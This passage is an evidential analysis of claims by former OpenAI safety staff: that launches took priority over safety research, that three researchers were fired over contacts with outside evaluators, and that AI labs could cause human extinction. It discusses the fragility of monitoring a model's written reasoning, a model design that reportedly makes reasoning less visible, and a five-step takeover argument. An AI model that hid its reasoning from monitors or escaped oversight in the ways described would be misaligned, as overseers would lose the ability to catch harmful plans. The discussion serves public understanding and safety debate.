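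Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with him, resigned the same week and wrote that he was sure the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most mental work.) Two people with nearly the same inside knowledge of the company gave opposite impressions of it. Sutskever's words deserve less weight, because OpenAI's exit agreements still threatened the equity of departing employees who criticised it, but not of those who praised it. He had also written the directors a long memo accusing Altman of lying. If a departing employee would write a warm farewell with probability 0.8 if they trusted the company and 0.5 if they distrusted it, the farewell has a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 in OpenAI's favour.

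Kokotajlo made a more specific complaint to Fortune (2024) that August. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying departments had a growing influence over what they could publish. He could have seen this happen to his own work, but he may have heard about other cases from colleagues. A blocked paper has an author, a draft and a date, so one person who produced such a draft would provide better evidence than several who only remember a chilling effect.

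Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, complained that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Shivon Zilis, another director with very different loyalties, later testified that the release had alarmed the board, so Toner's claim is well supported. But it doesn't show that ChatGPT was poorly tested, because a company can test a product thoroughly and still fail to tell its directors about it.

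The dates of the departures also matter. Gizmodo's account of turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders includes Leike, who left in May 2024, and Miles Brundage, who led the company's work on readiness for AGI and left that October. It also includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left about a year after Brundage, and the "Mission Alignment" team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026. Vallone's departure and the team's closure can't show much about OpenAI's priorities by 2024.

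Timing also limits what may be the most damaging report. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which the lawmakers, citing the New York Times, say two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. That would be a direct observation of managers putting a release date first, but it concerns the months before July 2026, so it makes it only somewhat more likely that managers had the same habit earlier. Until readers know who the two employees were, they can't tell whether they have already counted them among the critics.

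Most of the people who make this claim joined OpenAI to work on the dangers of AI and knew each other well there, so a shared outlook and conversations with each other link their verdicts. None of their three joint documents from 2024 and 2025 reports that all the signers saw the ranking.

### Five linked critics and one stranger

A calculation with assumed inputs shows what such a group can establish. Suppose five critics say that OpenAI put products first, and that each would say so with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. One report then has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that there is an even chance that all five took the view from one source. In the common-source model, the ratio for the five together is

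(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵)

or about 3.4. A reader who started at even odds should now be 77% sure, barely more than the 75% that the first critic alone would have justified.

A sixth witness of the same quality, with no link to the other five, multiplies the ratio by the full 3, which brings it to about 10, or 91%. Her report adds far more than those of the second, third, fourth and fifth critics did together. A reader who treats all six as independent gets 3⁶, or 729, and is 99.9% sure. That reader believes the chance of being wrong is about one in 730, when on these inputs it is about one in 11.

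The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Ratio for the linked critics | Ratio with the unconnected evidence | Probability from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 10 | 91% |
| Common source 90% likely | 3.0 | 9.1 | 90% |
| Common source 10% likely | 6.4 | 19 | 95% |
| Common source 1% likely | 36 | 107 | 99% |
| Ten linked critics instead of five | 3.0 | 9.1 | 90% |
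| Two unconnected witnesses instead of one | 3.4 | 30 | 97% |
| Weaker reports from everyone (0.6 against 0.4) | 1.7 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Stronger reports from everyone (0.6 against 0.06) | 11 | 113 | 99% |

Doubling the number of linked critics changes almost nothing. The chance of a common source also matters little unless it is close to zero. The quality of the reports and the reader's starting point matter most. If the critics would say much the same about a careful company, the probability that the claim is true drops to 71%. If they report something they would rarely have reason to say about a careful company, it rises to 99%. A reader who started at ten to one against the claim would end at even odds after hearing all six critics.

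The sixth witness also has to be independent of the critics. If there is the same even chance that she drew on their source, the six reports together have a ratio of 3.2, slightly lower than the ratio for the first five.

Nobody is an ideal independent witness to OpenAI in 2024. Calvin French-Owen, who likes the company, conceded that theoretical risks were "not the focus", but he arrived in the month Leike left. Mira Murati testified mainly about Altman's honesty. Rosie Campbell saw the safety teams close, but she had signed a brief with the other critics. OpenAI's records of who received how much computing power would be better evidence than any of their accounts, because the records don't depend on anyone's outlook. So far the public has only figures from anonymous insiders.

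The claim is therefore probably true if it means that OpenAI's leaders prioritized launches over the long-term research that Leike's team did. Given the assumed inputs, its probability is between 77% and 91%. The evidence is weaker for the broader claim that OpenAI neglected safety altogether, since French-Owen saw many people working on practical risks.

### Three dismissals on one day

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had worked together before OpenAI hired them. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the joint letter they wrote after losing their jobs, they recall starting a cross-industry position paper on "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. People can sometimes catch a model planning something harmful by reading this reasoning, and the paper called this opportunity new and fragile. Korbak had also worked at Anthropic, Wang had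 led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, which studies misaligned models.

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let outsiders examine a serious security incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Balesni also took part in the investigation.

The inquiry into the three seems to have begun with a leak. In September a news article described a new OpenAI model, Astra, whose design reportedly made its reasoning less visible to people. The Wall Street Journal later reported what followed, in an article that also appeared as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a summary, reports that OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings, asked them to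 unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt. He was then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety group whose staff OpenAI had allowed to examine records of the incident.

OpenAI dismissed all three on October 1. It said publicly that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that day.

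A week later the three published their letter, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they had not leaked the information about the new design and did not know who had. They said they had "no reason to leak it", because the article had undermined their efforts to get rival companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had also heard rumours about a memo to the board, which they said nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them. They asked the company to keep its promises to outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety groups.

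Each of them also posted a separate account on X. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) compared these accounts, in which they report different reasons.

| Person | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Who else could confirm or deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Whoever told him; METR, which declined to comment |
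| Mikita Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | The others on his exit call; the executives and directors he says he was working with |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | The executive; staff who can check the access records |

OpenAI responded that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", Chan reported. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

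On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared and with whom, why that was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers to eleven sets of questions by November 13. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply.

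### What the three can know about the motive

Each of the three has firsthand knowledge of their own dismissal and of what they were told that day. Only the people who made the decision have firsthand knowledge of the motive. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its corporate interests, and called the firing "pretextual". Jasmine Wang wrote that the company's reasons were "simply not adding up", and Korbak shares their concerns. Because the three had worked together for years and drafted a letter together in the week before they posted, their view of the motive should count as one inference, however many of them hold it.

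It may still be a good inference. There are at least three explanations to compare. OpenAI may have wanted to get rid of critics, the three may have passed on secrets, or the company may have suddenly tightened its rules and begun punishing conversations it used to encourage. The letter supports the third explanation about as well as the first, because it complains that people can now lose their jobs for conduct "considered normal last month". OpenAI had a reason to tighten its rules. Free Press Journal notes that only weeks earlier, an OpenAI engineer had been under arrest on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. Safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so a crackdown would affect them early even if nobody meant to punish dissent.

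The two sides may also be describing the same conversations, which Balesni remembers as talking "too much" to safety organisations and OpenAI calls mishandling sensitive information. If so, they agree about what he did but disagree about whether his job allowed it. He says that he worked with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything, which those people could confirm or deny.

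The three different reasons are weak evidence of a pretext, because three people who had each broken a different rule would also hear different reasons. It would be odd, though, for three unrelated breaches to end in dismissal on the same day. The leak inquiry would explain the timing, but neither Korbak nor Jasmine Wang says that OpenAI gave the leak as the reason. A misdirected email that Wang says she reported within minutes is also a strange reason to fire someone. Her case fits the phrase "for speaking up" worst, because opening an email isn't speaking to anyone.

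Both sides leave out important details. The letter corrects several rumours but does not mention the phones, Signal or Greenblatt. OpenAI has not publicly identified a document, a recipient or the rule that the three broke. Reports of the chats also differ. Free Press Journal writes that "some of them" had been messaging Greenblatt, while Constantin says OpenAI found disappearing messages in the chats of all three. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many security-conscious people use them routinely. But they may have erased evidence that could clear or implicate the three.

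OpenAI gave its explanation before the three accused it of anything, so it didn't invent the explanation to answer them. By the reasoning in *Tome*, this helps the company only a little, because any motive to hide retaliation would have existed by the time it fired them. The memo helps even less. Its author was responding to the three's recommendations and so must have known of their letter, and a company would deny punishing critics whether or not it had done so.

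The House Democrats relied on press reports, so they don't count as additional observers. Their signatures still matter because members of Congress may get answers that a reader cannot. Karl Koch and his co-authors defended the three in Fortune, but they help AI whistleblowers, so their support was predictable too.

Earlier firings give some reason for suspicion. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the firings based on one person with knowledge of the situation, could not say what either had leaked. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner had earlier received a formal warning for sending the directors a memo about weak security. He says the company later told him that this memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. If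 that is accurate, OpenAI admitted its motive, which is much better evidence than an inference from timing. This depends on his word, though Zvi had seen no denial when he discussed it in June 2024.

In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". These cases would make retaliation in October more likely if the earlier accusations were true, but those are unresolved too. People also hear about dismissed safety researchers more often than about dismissed employees in other roles, such as a salesman fired for forwarding a spreadsheet.

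This case lacks accounts from colleagues who did the same things and kept their jobs. If other staff talked to METR or Greenblatt just as freely, and OpenAI punished only the three who had campaigned for openness, the retaliation claim is strong. If similar conversations also got employees fired who had never campaigned, the claim is very weak.

On present evidence, the accounts of what OpenAI told each person are credible. Contact with outside safety groups probably contributed to the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni, since both men say so and the reported inquiry was about such contact. The claim that OpenAI fired all three *for speaking up* is unproven. The relevant policy, any surviving messages and the record of the decision could quickly strengthen or weaken it.

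### Whether the labs could kill everyone

Nobody has observed the end of humanity, so this claim has no first observers. The people who make it follow arguments that Yudkowsky and others published years before OpenAI existed. Their vocabulary can be traced too. The October letter credits Jasmine Wang with coining the term "pacing", and *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, then popularised it. Signers who rely on the same arguments are likely to share the same errors, so each extra name adds very little evidence.

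Learning an argument from someone else is no fault, and a proof is no weaker because a thousand people read it in the same book. It does mean that a reader has to judge the argument itself. A common version has five steps:

1. The labs will build AI that is better than people at nearly all mental work, including building AI.
2. Training will not reliably give these systems the aims that their makers intend.
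3. People will not notice this in time to correct it.
4. A system with the wrong aims will be able to kill everyone, and will do so on purpose or as a side effect.
5. Governments and companies will not stop the process first.

Insiders can help with some steps much more than others. On the first step, Nicholas Joseph is reporting something he sees when he says that models do more of his team's work every month. On the second, Evan Hubinger is in a good position to know that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but his admission doesn't show that nobody will find one.

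The third step is the one best confirmed by people outside the circle of critics. The three fired researchers wrote that people are losing the ability to monitor frontier models. They quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called that ability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Koch points out that OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra describes the model as harder to monitor. A company gains little by saying this about its new product. Pachocki also co-wrote a paper on monitoring AI reasoning, so he shares some of the critics' outlook, but a measured drop in monitorability does not depend on what anyone believes. Korbak worked on finding the cause of the drop, and his results would be more useful to a reader than his signature.

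Lab experience helps little in judging the fourth step, which depends on biology, weapons and how hard it would be for machines to defeat every human defence. The fifth is a forecast about politics. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls an argument from 2023 that a pause should wait until AI is good enough to help with alignment research, when even a six-month pause would achieve a lot. Someone who accepts the first four steps can still think extinction unlikely if they expect such a late pause, but not if they expect the companies to keep racing through that period.

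Small disagreements about the steps produce large ones about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step a probability of 90%, assuming the earlier ones have happened, ends up at 59%, while someone who gives each step 50% ends up at 3%. Kokotajlo's 70% would correspond to about 93% for each step, and 10%, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, to about 63%. The two men were estimating somewhat different things, but two colleagues could easily differ this much after reading the same test results.

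Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also mislead. Dividing a disaster into more steps can make it look improbable if we ignore that one failure makes the next more likely. A single list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same disaster. So the product is better for finding where two people disagree than for estimating the disaster's probability.

Selection affects these forecasts too, and nobody has surveyed a representative sample of lab staff step by step.

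The claim is easier to defend than it sounds because even a 1% chance would satisfy the word "could". It is credible in that modest sense, mainly because the companies' own scientists concede parts of the second and third steps. The former employees' agreement does almost nothing to show whether the chance is 1%, 10% or 70%.
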